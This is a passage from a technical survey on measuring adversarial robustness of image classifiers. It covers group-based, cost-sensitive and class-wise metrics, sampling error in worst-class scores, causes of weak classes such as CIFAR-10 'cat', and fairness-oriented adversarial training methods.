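They also tested a face-recognition network covering 60 people and two robust ImageNet networks, choosing the source and target groups at random. Group-based robustness varied widely with the choice of groups, even on a single network. The untargeted or targeted score sometimes fell outside the range of group-based scores, so no fixed correction could convert either one into group-based robustness.

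Measuring group-based robustness by brute force takes one targeted attack per target class. To save time, Lin and colleagues designed losses that cover the whole group in a single run. Apart from a tiny constant, one of them is

loss = sum over classes i outside T of max(0, z_i − highest score in T)

The attack lowers this loss, which reaches zero once some class in T scores higher than every class outside T. With 50 targets, attacking a batch of ten ImageNet images took about 280 seconds by brute force and 5 seconds with this loss.

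The shortcut is less dependable than brute force. Depending on the groups and the loss, its success rate was between 0.62 and 1.15 times that of brute force on ImageNet, and between 0.30 and 1.21 times on the face data. At 0.30, a tester would miss 70% of the successes that brute force finds. The shortcut is still far better than aiming at one random member of the group, which on ImageNet succeeded at most about a seventh as often.

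### Cost-sensitive robustness

A test on a group counts every error inside the group as equally bad and ignores every error outside it. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) make finer distinctions by giving each source-target pair a cost, C(s, t), which is zero for harmless errors. The cost of an input is the sum of C(s, t) over all the target classes an attacker might make the model predict for it. The robust cost is the average of these sums over all inputs whose class has at least one nonzero cost.

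In the invented traffic-sign example, suppose that reading a stop sign as "50 km/h" has a cost of 5, reading it as "80 km/h" has a cost of 10, and every other error has a cost of 0. The average cost per stop sign is then (2 × 5 + 1 × 10)/100 = 0.2 for model A and (24 × 5 + 19 × 10)/100 = 3.1 for model B.

Zhang and Evans calculate the cost using certification instead of attacks. They count an error unless their method can prove that no perturbation within the budget causes it, so their figure is an upper bound on the cost, while a figure from attacks is a lower bound.

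On a small MNIST network trained for general robustness, results varied greatly between pairs of digits. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the method could not rule out a change to "9" for 0.26% of the 1s, or a change to "4" for 10% of the 9s. Digits that look alike to people were generally harder to protect from each other.

Zhang and Evans then included the costs in the training objective, so that the network learned to resist the costly errors in particular. The table gives the share of relevant test images that the method could not certify against those errors.

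| Errors with a cost | General robust training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| The ten most vulnerable pairs | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| Any odd digit read as another digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |

The error rate on unaltered digits did not rise in any of these cases. The gains were largest when few pairs had a nonzero cost and smallest when half of all pairs did. The training puts no weight on pairs with a cost of zero, so the network may not have become more robust to those errors.

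Cost-sensitive training also worked with graded costs. Zhang and Evans considered a forger who wants to raise the amount on a cheque. They set the cost of misreading a digit as a larger one to the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 2 costs 1 and reading it as a 9 costs 64. Cost-sensitive training lowered the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947.

They acknowledge that the method works only for small models and simple limits on the attacker. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified 31.8% of unaltered images after general robust training, and they tested it with perturbations of at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. The cost matrix does not have these restrictions, so a tester can apply it to the results of ordinary attacks on a model of any size.

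### Choosing between them

A general test is the right choice when comparing a model with published results, or when nobody knows yet which errors will do harm. A very good result also limits how often any specific error can occur. If perturbations within the budget can change the answer for at most 1% of stop signs, they can make the model read at most 1% as speed limit signs. A poor result is less informative, since the errors behind it may be dangerous or harmless.

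A targeted test measures a specific risk directly, but a good result does not show that a model avoids other errors. Adversarial Logit Pairing was a defence for ImageNet models. Its developers had tried to show only that it resisted targeted attacks. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) found that it withstood neither targeted nor untargeted attacks. Resistance to targeted attacks alone is the weaker claim, because every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

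Results for one target may not hold for another. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested perturbations calculated on a different model from the one attacked. On one CIFAR-100 network, 95.3% of attacks aimed at "bicycle" succeeded, but only 14.6% of those aimed at "road" did. On a network with a different design, the success rate for "road" was 93.1%. A tester who had tried only "road" on the first network would have badly underestimated the danger from attacks aimed at other targets.

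Testing every pair takes too much compute when there are many classes. With K classes there are K(K − 1) pairs: 90 for CIFAR-10, 1,806 for the German traffic signs, 9,900 for CIFAR-100 and 999,000 for ImageNet. Each image needs K − 1 targeted attacks. At 200 passes per attack, the full table for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 10 billion passes, compared with 90 million for nine targets per image. A narrow targeted test, such as attacking 100 stop signs towards two speed limits, takes only 40,000 passes.

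Carlini and colleagues recommend using both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating which is which. Using both makes sense when any error is unwelcome but some are much worse than others, as with traffic signs. When there are few classes, one set of targeted attacks can serve both purposes, as in the tables for Models A and B. The tester has to run the attack on every target, even after one has succeeded, and record the class the model actually chose. Stopping at the first error saves time but leaves the rest of the row unknown.

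## Measuring robustness class by class

The last column of the traffic-sign tables lists the errors for each true class. Splitting a test's result this way reveals weak classes that the overall figure hides. It requires no further attacks, because the tester already knows the true class of every image. Summarising the per-class figures is harder, as is telling whether a class is weak or its error count is high by chance.

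### Five measures

Class-wise robust accuracy is robust accuracy computed separately for the inputs of each true class k:

R_k = (class-k inputs still correct after the attack) / (all class-k test inputs)

If the tester has run a minimum-norm attack, the median distance to an error within each class is a second measure. It is the budget at which the class's own robustness curve falls to 50%. The two measures can disagree, as in these invented ℓ∞ distances for ten images from each of two classes, in steps of 1/255:

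| | Distances | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 40% | 5.5/255 |
| Class 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 10, 15, 18, 20 | 40% | 1.5/255 |

The classes look equally robust at the usual budget, but much smaller perturbations are enough for most images in class 2.

Three more measures summarise all the classes at once. The worst-class score is the lowest R_k. The gap is the highest R_k minus the lowest. The normalised standard deviation, or NSD, is the standard deviation of the R_k divided by their average. The next table applies these measures to two CIFAR-10 networks attacked with PGD in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021). One network was trained with ordinary adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a variant that penalises the network when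 a perturbation changes its output.

| | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Average robust accuracy | 52.1% | 56.3% |
| Best class (automobile) | 71.6% | 80.6% |
| Worst class (cat) | 25.3% | 29.4% |
| Gap | 46.3 points | 51.2 points |
| NSD | 0.287 | 0.288 |

TRADES does better on the worst-class score, worse on the gap between the best and worst classes, and the same on NSD. Its gap is wider only because "automobile" improved more than "cat" did. A gap can also shrink because the best class gets worse, so a tester who wants every class protected should look at the worst-class score first.

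All five measures describe a class as a whole, so they do not identify the individual inputs that are easiest to attack. Jung and Szyller point out this limitation for robust accuracy in general.

### Large gaps on balanced data

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found large differences in robustness between classes, even on datasets with the same number of training images per class. A class with fewer images than the others would be expected to do worse, but that can't explain the differences on these datasets. They wrote down their questions and methods before running the main experiments, which makes it less likely that they picked out striking results afterwards.

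On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 92.9% on unaltered images, and its accuracy on its worst class was about 9 points lower. An adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 78.9% on the same kind of images, with its worst class about 30 points lower. Its robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under attack, was 48.8% overall and more than 30 points lower on the "cat" class.

Benz and colleagues then tested whether the pattern depends on the network. For each network, they listed how far each class lay above or below the average, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Similarity between different designs was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, above 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. MNIST was the exception, at 0.64 for the two designs compared. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay made even less difference, with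 similarities above 0.97. These results show that the dataset largely determines which classes are hard, but the comparisons used unaltered images, so they don't show that the same classes are weak under attack.

Tian and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks on six datasets and compared robust accuracy between the best and worst class. The gap was 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs, mostly of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10), and it reached 80 points on ImageNet. Even on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, the gap was 6 points. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures come from 12 randomly chosen classes, so the gaps across all classes are probably larger.

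They also tested four defences against five attacks on CIFAR-10. In all 20 combinations, "automobile" was the most robust class and "cat" the least. Some margins were tiny, and in one case "cat" was only half a point below "bird". The 20 results also share the same test images, so they are not independent. But the gap between "cat" and "automobile" was usually about 40 points, which is far too large to be explained by the choice of images.

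Whether adversarial training makes classes less equal depends on the measure. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the average and the normalized standard deviation (NSD) for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one. Multiplying the average by the NSD gives each network's standard deviation.

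| | Average | Standard deviation | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, unaltered images | 94.57% | 3.3 points | 0.035 |
| Adversarially trained, unaltered images | 84.03% | 9.9 points | 0.118 |
| Undefended, FGSM | 18.60% | 8.1 points | 0.436 |
| Adversarially trained, FGSM | 56.71% | 16.0 points | 0.283 |

On unaltered images, adversarial training increases the spread by either measure. Under FGSM, it doubles the spread in points but lowers NSD, because average accuracy more than doubles. Under PGD, the undefended network gets every image wrong, so the spread between its classes is zero and NSD is undefined, because it divides by the average.

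### Weak attacks hide weak classes

The measured gap also depends on the attack. For the network with ordinary adversarial training, Tian and colleagues obtained these robust accuracies:

| Attack | All classes | Automobile | Cat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from an undefended network | 80.2% | 87.7% | 68.3% | 19.4 points |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 81.2% | 41.5% | 39.7 points |
| PGD | 52.1% | 71.6% | 25.3% | 46.3 points |

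Moving from FGSM to PGD lowers accuracy on "automobile" by 9.6 points and on "cat" by 16.2. A tester who used only the transfer attack would have measured a gap between the two classes less than half as large as the one under PGD.

PGD can miss errors in weak classes. Cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability, and an adversarially trained network often gives several animals similar probabilities. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 1.0 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "deer". The weights are 0.33 for "dog" and 0.27 for "deer", so each attack step combines a push toward "dog" with a push toward "deer", and the two may conflict.

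Tian and colleagues' Temperature-PGD multiplies all the scores by a constant before calculating the loss. With a factor of 5, the weights in this example become 0.24 and 0.09, and the attack concentrates on "dog". The researchers tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 50 and kept the best one for each network.

This lowered overall robust accuracy by only 0.3 points on the network with ordinary adversarial training, but by much more on a network trained with hypersphere embedding, a defence that leaves the probabilities unusually even.

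| Network with hypersphere embedding | PGD | Temperature-PGD, factor 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 60.7% | 50.4% |
| Automobile | 79.3% | 71.8% |
| Bird | 41.0% | 33.3% |
| Cat | 34.5% | 17.6% |
| Deer | 47.9% | 23.0% |

"Deer" looked more robust than "bird" under PGD, but the stronger attack reversed their order. A poor attack can therefore misidentify which classes are weak, as well as underestimate how weak they are. Margin loss also concentrates on the leading wrong class, so a tester who already uses it would probably see a smaller change from switching to the stronger attack.

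### Where the errors go

Errors under attack stay mostly within groups of similar classes. Tian and colleagues recorded how the TRADES network classified all 1,000 test images of cats under Temperature-PGD. It classified 262 correctly and mistook 254 for dogs, 139 for frogs, 113 for deer, 82 for birds, 53 for horses and the remaining 97 for vehicles. Other animals account for 87% of the errors.

If attacks often make a network mistake class A for class B, they usually make it mistake B for A about as often. On SVHN, the digits 6 and 8 form such a pair. Benz and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary errors on CIFAR-100, where networks confused the classes within "people" with each other but almost never with reptiles. The next section discusses why similar classes should be weak and whether training can help.

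Class-wise robust accuracy describes a class as a source of errors. A class can also be weak as a destination, if attacks easily turn images of other classes into it. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, measure this with the Class False Positive Score:

CFPS(c) = (inputs of other classes that the model labels c) / (all misclassified inputs)

The scores add up to 1 across all classes. The invented table below gives a model's answers for 100 attacked images from each of three classes.

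| True class | Answer "cat" | Answer "deer" | Answer "dog" | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% |
| Deer | 45 | 35 | 20 | 35% |
| Dog | 35 | 5 | 60 | 60% |
| CFPS | 80/145 = 55% | 15/145 = 10% | 50/145 = 34% | |

"Deer" is the weakest source, but "cat" is by far the weakest destination.

Medi and colleagues found this pattern in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, averaged over six networks, "deer" images were classified correctly least often, and misclassified images were most often labeled "cat". In targeted attacks on one network at a budget of 2/255, attacks aimed at "cat" succeeded more often than those aimed at "deer".

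Their weakest source differs from that of Tian and colleagues, who found "cat" weakest every time. This may be because a network that readily predicts "cat" gets more cats right and more deer wrong. "Cat" and "deer" were also close in some of Tian and colleagues' results, so a different selection of networks could easily reverse their order.

CFPS gives only each class's share of the errors, so a model with ten errors can have the same scores as a model with a thousand. Dividing the number of inputs misclassified as a class by the number of inputs from other classes gives a rate. In the invented table, attacks make the model label 80 of the 200 deer and dogs as cats, or 40%, and 15 of the 200 cats and dogs as deer, or 7.5%.

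### A per-class score without attacks

Attacking every test image takes a lot of computation. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, propose a score that needs only one forward pass per image. A generative model produces images of known classes, and the classifier's outputs for each image, converted to values p between 0 and 1, give

g(x) = √(π/2) · max( p_y − highest wrong p, 0 )

The constant √(π/2) is about 1.25. Li and colleagues describe g as a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to an error and average it over the images to score the model. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the method was about 800 to 2,000 times as fast as AutoAttack.

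Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, average g separately for each class. Writing Ω_k for the average of class k, K for the number of classes and Ω̄ for the mean of the Ω_k, they summarise the results with four formulas:

| Summary | Formula |
|---|---|
| Worst-Case Class Robustness | min Ω_k |
| Robustness Disparity Index | max Ω_k − min Ω_k |
| Normalised Robustness Gini Coefficient | Σᵢ Σⱼ \|Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ\| / (2K² · Ω̄) |
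| Fairness-Penalised GREAT Score | Ω̄ − λ · (max Ω_k − min Ω_k), with λ = 0.5 |

The first two are the worst-class score and the gap, applied to Ω_k instead of robust accuracy. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is zero when all classes are equal. Like NSD, it is relative to the average. The last formula subtracts half the gap from the mean, though the one half is arbitrary.

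Shah and colleagues scored the robustness of each class in 22 robust models from RobustBench. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" was the strongest in ten. These findings broadly agree with the results of Tian and colleagues' attacks, which supports using the score as a rough guide to weak classes.

They also report that more robust models have larger gaps. The published figures for the 17 CIFAR-10 models do give a rank correlation of 0.90 between the overall score and the gap, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. But the correlation between the overall score and the Gini coefficient is −0.81, so by that measure the models with higher scores are more equal. Two models illustrate the difference:

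| | Overall score | Worst class | Gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.218 (cat) | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.047 (dog) | 0.111 | 0.194 |

The weakest class of Augustin2020 has a higher score than any class of Wu2020, so its larger gap does not mean it is less robust on cats than Wu2020. Both the score and the gap also increase when a network is generally more confident. The gap has a correlation of only 0.60 with the models' robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

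#### What the certificate assumes

A confidence gap guarantees a distance only if the rate at which the gap can shrink is limited. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves such a limit for smoothed functions. When a function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to its input, the result changes by at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit of ℓ2 distance. The constant in g is the inverse of this number. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that limits of this kind depend only on the noise level, not on the original network, and that the resulting certificate applies to the smoothed classifier.

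The GF-Score uses the original network, without noise. If the network's confidence gap is 0.8, then g is 1.0. But if the gap shrinks by 10 per unit of distance, it reaches zero after only 0.08 units, and the network errs beyond that point.

The same problem appears when the raw scores are rescaled. If p comes from a softmax, the conversion used in cross-entropy, multiplying all the raw scores by a large constant leaves every prediction and every distance to an error unchanged, but pushes g towards 1.25 for every correctly classified image, however close it is to a boundary. g can therefore exceed the distance, which a valid lower bound cannot do, so it is better treated as a measure of confidence than as a guarantee.

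Li and colleagues found that the average score was below the average perturbation from Carlini and Wagner's attack on all 17 CIFAR-10 models. That makes the scores plausible for those models. But the attack gives only an upper bound on the true distance, so the comparison cannot confirm that the scores are lower bounds.

The generated images must also represent each class well, because unconvincing images of cats will make "cat" look weak. The distance is measured in ℓ2, while the five ImageNet models come from an ℓ∞ ranking. Even if the highest overall score among them, 0.545, were a true ℓ2 distance, it would guarantee robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.36/255 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with the usual budget of 4/255.

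#### What the calibration supports

Because g depends on the scale of the raw scores, Shah and colleagues divide those scores by a temperature T before calculating g. Li and colleagues chose T to match the results of an attack. Shah and colleagues avoid running attacks by choosing the T that makes the ranking of models agree best with the models' accuracy on unaltered images.

This assumes that more accurate models are also more robust. The assumption may hold among similar defences, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, but it fails if the collection includes an undefended model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the undefended CIFAR-10 network was over 10 percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained one on unaltered images, but its accuracy under PGD was 0%.

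Shah and colleagues report that calibration raised the rank correlation with robust accuracy from 0.662 to 0.871 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.900 to 1.000 on ImageNet. The uncalibrated CIFAR-10 scores in their appendix reproduce the 0.662, but the calibrated ones give only about 0.52, so the claimed improvement is doubtful. The ImageNet result covers five models and uses a temperature of T = 0.10, which multiplies the raw scores by ten and brings the resulting score closer to 1.25 times ordinary accuracy. They also don't report how well ordinary accuracy alone predicts the ranking, which is the obvious baseline.

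To check that the score ranks the classes within a model correctly, a tester has to attack some of those classes, because even a perfect ranking of models would not show this. Li and colleagues did a small check of this kind on DeepFace, a face-analysis system they used to classify gender. Under Square Attack, robust accuracy was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for faces without. It was 72.6% for young faces and 84.4% for old ones. The score put both pairs in the same order.

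### Sampling error and the unluckiest class

A class's measured robust accuracy varies with the test images chosen. If the true rate is p and the class has n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The table gives this range for a true rate of 30%. The third column gives the average result for the lowest-scoring of 100 hypothetical classes that all have this true rate.

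| Images per class | 95% range for one class | Lowest of 100 equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (as in CIFAR-10) | ±3 points | 26% |
| 100 (as in CIFAR-100) | ±9 points | 19% |
| 50 (as in ImageNet) | ±13 points | 15% |

If every class has the same true rate of 30% and is tested on 100 images, the lowest result averages 19% and the highest about 42%, a gap of 23 points. An ordinary 95% interval around the lowest result would run from about 11% to 27%, which excludes the true rate. The interval is misleading because the tester chose the class for its low result.

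Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual measures of differences between groups are all biased upwards in this way. For the variance, the bias has a simple form:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the measured variance. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance was zero. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, produced 95% intervals that never included zero, even with the correction, because resampling adds noise a second time. After a second correction for that noise, the intervals included zero in 99.7% of runs.

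The correction barely changes the large gaps reported above. Zhao and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network with AutoAttack and measured an average robust accuracy of 21.78% and an NSD of 0.747, which implies a standard deviation of 16.3 points. Removing the sampling error lowers that figure only to about 15.8. Most of the spread is therefore real, though which class ranks worst may still be due to chance.

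Small gaps between classes are less certain. Shah and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 images per class, every CIFAR-10 class score is within 0.069 of its true value with 95% confidence. A gap is the difference between two class scores, so its error could be twice as large, about 0.14. This is more than the gap of 0.111 measured for Wu2020. The bound is cautious, but within it Wu2020 could be equally robust on every class.

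A tester who suspects a weak class can guard against chance in several ways:

- **Test the suspected class on fresh images.** The first test then only selects the class, and the second measures it. If the class was merely unlucky, its result should return to about 30%, and an ordinary 95% interval is valid again. If no new images are available, the tester can split the existing ones, at the cost of wider intervals.
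- **Widen the intervals to allow for the number of classes.** The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 100 classes, each interval needs 99.95% confidence instead of 95%, which widens the range from ±9 to ±16 points with 100 images per class. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, it widens from ±2.8 to ±4.1 points, and "cat" remains clearly weak.
- **Average the worst 10% of classes.** Zhao and colleagues do this for CIFAR-100 because a single class has so few images. The average is steadier but still biased. With 100 equal classes at 30%, the ten lowest would average about 22%. Zhao and colleagues' network scored 2.3% on this measure, when chance alone would have given about 15%.

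The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work when a class's robust accuracy is near 0%. If all 50 images of a class fail, the formula gives a range of ±0, while an exact binomial interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

Choosing a model by its test scores can also inflate those scores. Zhao and colleagues note that the worst-class score fluctuates a lot during training, even as the average settles. They save several versions of each network and keep the one with the best mean of its average and worst-class scores. A tester who chooses a version this way should measure its final worst-class score on images not used in the choice.

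## Why some classes are weak and whether training can strengthen them

Classes such as "cat" in CIFAR-10 are weak even though every class has the same number of training images. Researchers have proposed three explanations, more than one of which can be true. A weak class may lie close to other classes, its images may vary more than those of other classes, or adversarial training may widen an existing difference.

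### Classes that lie close together

If two classes lie close together, a small perturbation can carry an input from one to the other. Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether the distances between classes predict where errors go. They grouped inputs by the model's predicted label and measured the distance between groups in four ways:

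- **t-SNE distance.** t-SNE is a method that maps inputs to points in a plane and tries to keep similar inputs together. The distance is the one between the centres of the two groups on this map.
- **Euclidean distance.** This is the straight-line distance between the centres in the full input space.
- **Cosine distance.** This is the Euclidean distance, adjusted for the angle between the two centres.
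- **Hopping distance.** Each input has links to its nearest neighbours. The distance is the number of links on the shortest route from an input to one in the other class.

For each source class, the researchers assumed that an attack was more likely to end in a nearby class than in a distant one. They added up these probabilities over all source classes to predict the four most likely destinations. The hopping distance fitted the results of FGSM attacks best. With it, the method's accuracy was 99.9% and 94.4% on two CIFAR-10 networks, 64.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and 55.3% on MNIST. If accuracy means the share of errors that land in the four predicted classes, four classes picked at random would average 40%. Distance therefore predicted destinations well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on MNIST, where the classes lay well apart and almost every class was a possible destination.

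Pan and colleagues used only a single-step attack, on networks without defences. They also predicted which classes misclassified inputs are assigned to, which may not be the classes those inputs belong to.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, tested weak source classes more directly. They trained one robust network on "cat" and four other CIFAR-10 animals, and another on "cat" and the four kinds of vehicle. "Cat" had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. The cat images, and therefore the variation among them, were the same in both, so the other classes must have caused the difference.

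They also trained networks to tell "bird" from one other class at a time. Accuracy on "bird" was lowest against "deer", the nearest of the three classes they tried, higher against "horse" and highest against "truck".

Across all ten classes, robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the others and had no clear relation to variation within the class. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers measured the distances inside a robust network. A network that confuses cats with dogs is likely to represent them as similar, so a short distance may partly result from the confusion.

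Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, reduced this problem by using two networks. In a map made from an undefended network, cats lay near dogs, birds and deer, and far from automobiles and trucks, though they caution that such maps can distort larger distances. When they attacked a separate, adversarially trained network, most of the confusion was among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs.

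### Classes that vary more internally

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, showed mathematically how variation within a class can make it weak. Their model works as follows:

1. There are two equally common classes, and each input is a list of d numbers. In one class, every number follows a bell curve centred on η. In the other, the centre is −η.
2. The bell curve of the first class is K times as wide, with K greater than 1. This is the only difference in difficulty between the classes.
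3. The classifier is linear. Every number is equally informative, so the best classifier adds them up and compares the total with a threshold.
4. Ordinary training sets the threshold where the average error is lowest. The wide class still has more errors than the narrow one.
5. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst perturbation moves every number by ε towards the other class. Adversarial training is therefore the same as ordinary training on two classes whose centres are at η − ε and −(η − ε).
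6. When the centres are closer together, the best threshold lies further towards the wide class. Adversarial training therefore raises the wide class's error on unaltered inputs and lowers the narrow class's.

For example, suppose the input is a single number, the two classes are centred at −2 and 2 with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and ε = 1.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
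| Threshold | −0.34 | 0.24 |
| Narrow class, error on unaltered inputs | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Wide class, error on unaltered inputs | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Narrow class, error under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Wide class, error under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Average error under attack | 25.3% | 23.0% |

Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack by only 2.3 percentage points, but it creates a 24-point gap between two classes that had been about equally weak. Training moves the threshold to the right because the attack pushes many narrow-class inputs into the region between the centres, where they are more densely packed than the wide-class inputs. The move therefore corrects more errors in the narrow class than it causes in the wide one.

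In this model, adversarial training can widen a difference between classes, but the result rests on strong assumptions: the classifier is linear, training finds the best threshold exactly, the spread is the same in every direction, and the budget is smaller than η. The model also has only two classes, so each is as far from the other, and distance alone cannot make one weaker.

Lee and colleagues extended the model by moving the centre of the narrow class further away, which reduces both the wide class's error and the gap. In the numerical example, increasing the distance between the centres from 4 units to 6 reduces the gap under attack from 24 points to 7. Variation therefore matters most when the classes are close together.

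### How adversarial training widens the gap

Xu and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. The table gives both networks' error rates on the ordinary network's two worst and two best classes.

| | Ordinary, unaltered images | Adversarially trained, unaltered images | Adversarially trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
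| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

PGD made the ordinary network misclassify every image in all four classes, so adversarial training helped each of them. It helped "automobile" far more than "cat", which also lost far more accuracy on unaltered images.

The increase in errors on unaltered images looks less uneven across classes in relative terms. The error rate roughly tripled for cats, dogs and automobiles, and nearly doubled for ships. Much of the wider gap between classes could therefore come from a general rise in errors that multiplied existing differences.

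The two-class model also predicts that adversarial training lowers the error on the easier class. But on CIFAR-10, errors on unaltered images rose even for easier classes such as automobiles and ships. A shift of the boundary towards the harder classes cannot account for that rise, so the model explains at most part of what happens in a real network.

### Whether the weakness belongs to the data or the model

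Shah and colleagues found that "cat" was the weakest class in most of the CIFAR-10 models they scored, and they suggest that class weakness is an intrinsic property of the data. But all of those models learned the same ten classes and had training meant to make them robust, so the shared weakness could come from the data, that training, or both.

In the five-class experiments, the same cat images could form the weakest class or the strongest, so a class's weakness depends on the whole set of classes that the network has to tell apart.

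Training also affects how weak a class is. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that the class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images may not be the one with the lowest on the test images. A class's rank therefore depends partly on how well the network's training carries over to new images. If training the same network design on the same data in a different way can strengthen a weak class, the data alone do not determine how weak it is.

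### Changing a class's weight or budget

The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss of a weak class by a weight greater than 1, so that errors on that class count more during training. Benz and colleagues tested this on a single class. A weight of 20 increased its accuracy only from 83.7% to 84.6%, while a weight of 100 increased it to 97.0%.

Xu and colleagues developed a more selective method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL). It divides a class's robust error into two parts:

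robust error = error on unaltered inputs + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until an attack changes them. FRL measures both parts on 300 held-out images per class. If a class exceeds the average over all classes on either part by more than a set limit, such as 5 percentage points, FRL raises the weight on that part for that class.

Weights alone did not work well for the boundary error. Giving the boundary error of "deer" up to 4.5 times the usual weight reduced it but raised the error on unaltered deer images. FRL can therefore also enlarge the perturbation budget used to train a class, up to 16/255. In a separate test on "deer", a larger training budget reduced the boundary error without raising the error on unaltered images.

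Under PGD, the worst-class error was 82.7% with ordinary adversarial training. FRL lowered it to 73.3% with weights alone, 75.5% with budgets alone and 69.5% with both.

Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA) also sets a separate budget for each class. According to Zhi and colleagues, it adjusts these budgets and the strength of the robustness penalty during training, based on each class's robust accuracy on held-out images. It also changes how training averages the network's parameters over time.

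FRL and CFA adjust each class according to its own results. Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), the method of Lee and colleagues, also considers which classes it is confused with. It compares the classes in pairs and moves weight from the easier class to the harder one. The amount moved is

(average probability of the easier class on images of the harder class) × (average probability of the easier class on its own images)

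Suppose a network with three classes gives these average probabilities:

| Images of | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Dogs | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Trucks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

All weights start at 1. A weight of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 moves from "dog" to "cat", 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 moves from "truck" to "cat", and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 moves from "truck" to "dog". The final weights are 1.32 for "cat", 0.80 for "dog" and 0.88 for "truck". "Dog" has the smallest weight because cats are mostly mistaken for dogs, even though "truck" is the easiest class.

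DAFA multiplies both the loss on unaltered images and the training budget by these weights. If the usual budget is 8/255, it uses about 10.6/255 for cats and 6.4/255 for dogs. On CIFAR-10, weighting the loss alone raised worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% to 28.1%, adjusting the budget alone raised it to 23.6%, and doing both raised it to 30.5%.

*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) introduces another method, BAT, which also accounts for some classes being easier targets than others. It is designed to balance the classes both as sources and as targets.

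### Changing what training minimises

Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) replaces the average over classes in the training objective with a maximum:

min over θ of max over classes k of R_k

Here R_k is the average loss of class k under attack. In practice, the Hedge algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards classes with high losses.

Concentrating all the effort on one class can make training unstable. Zhi and colleagues therefore limit how far the class weights may move from equality. Their method, class-optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), looks for the weights within this limit that make the weighted loss as high as possible. This search has an exact solution, so training can simply minimise

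average of the R_k + √(η × variance of the R_k)

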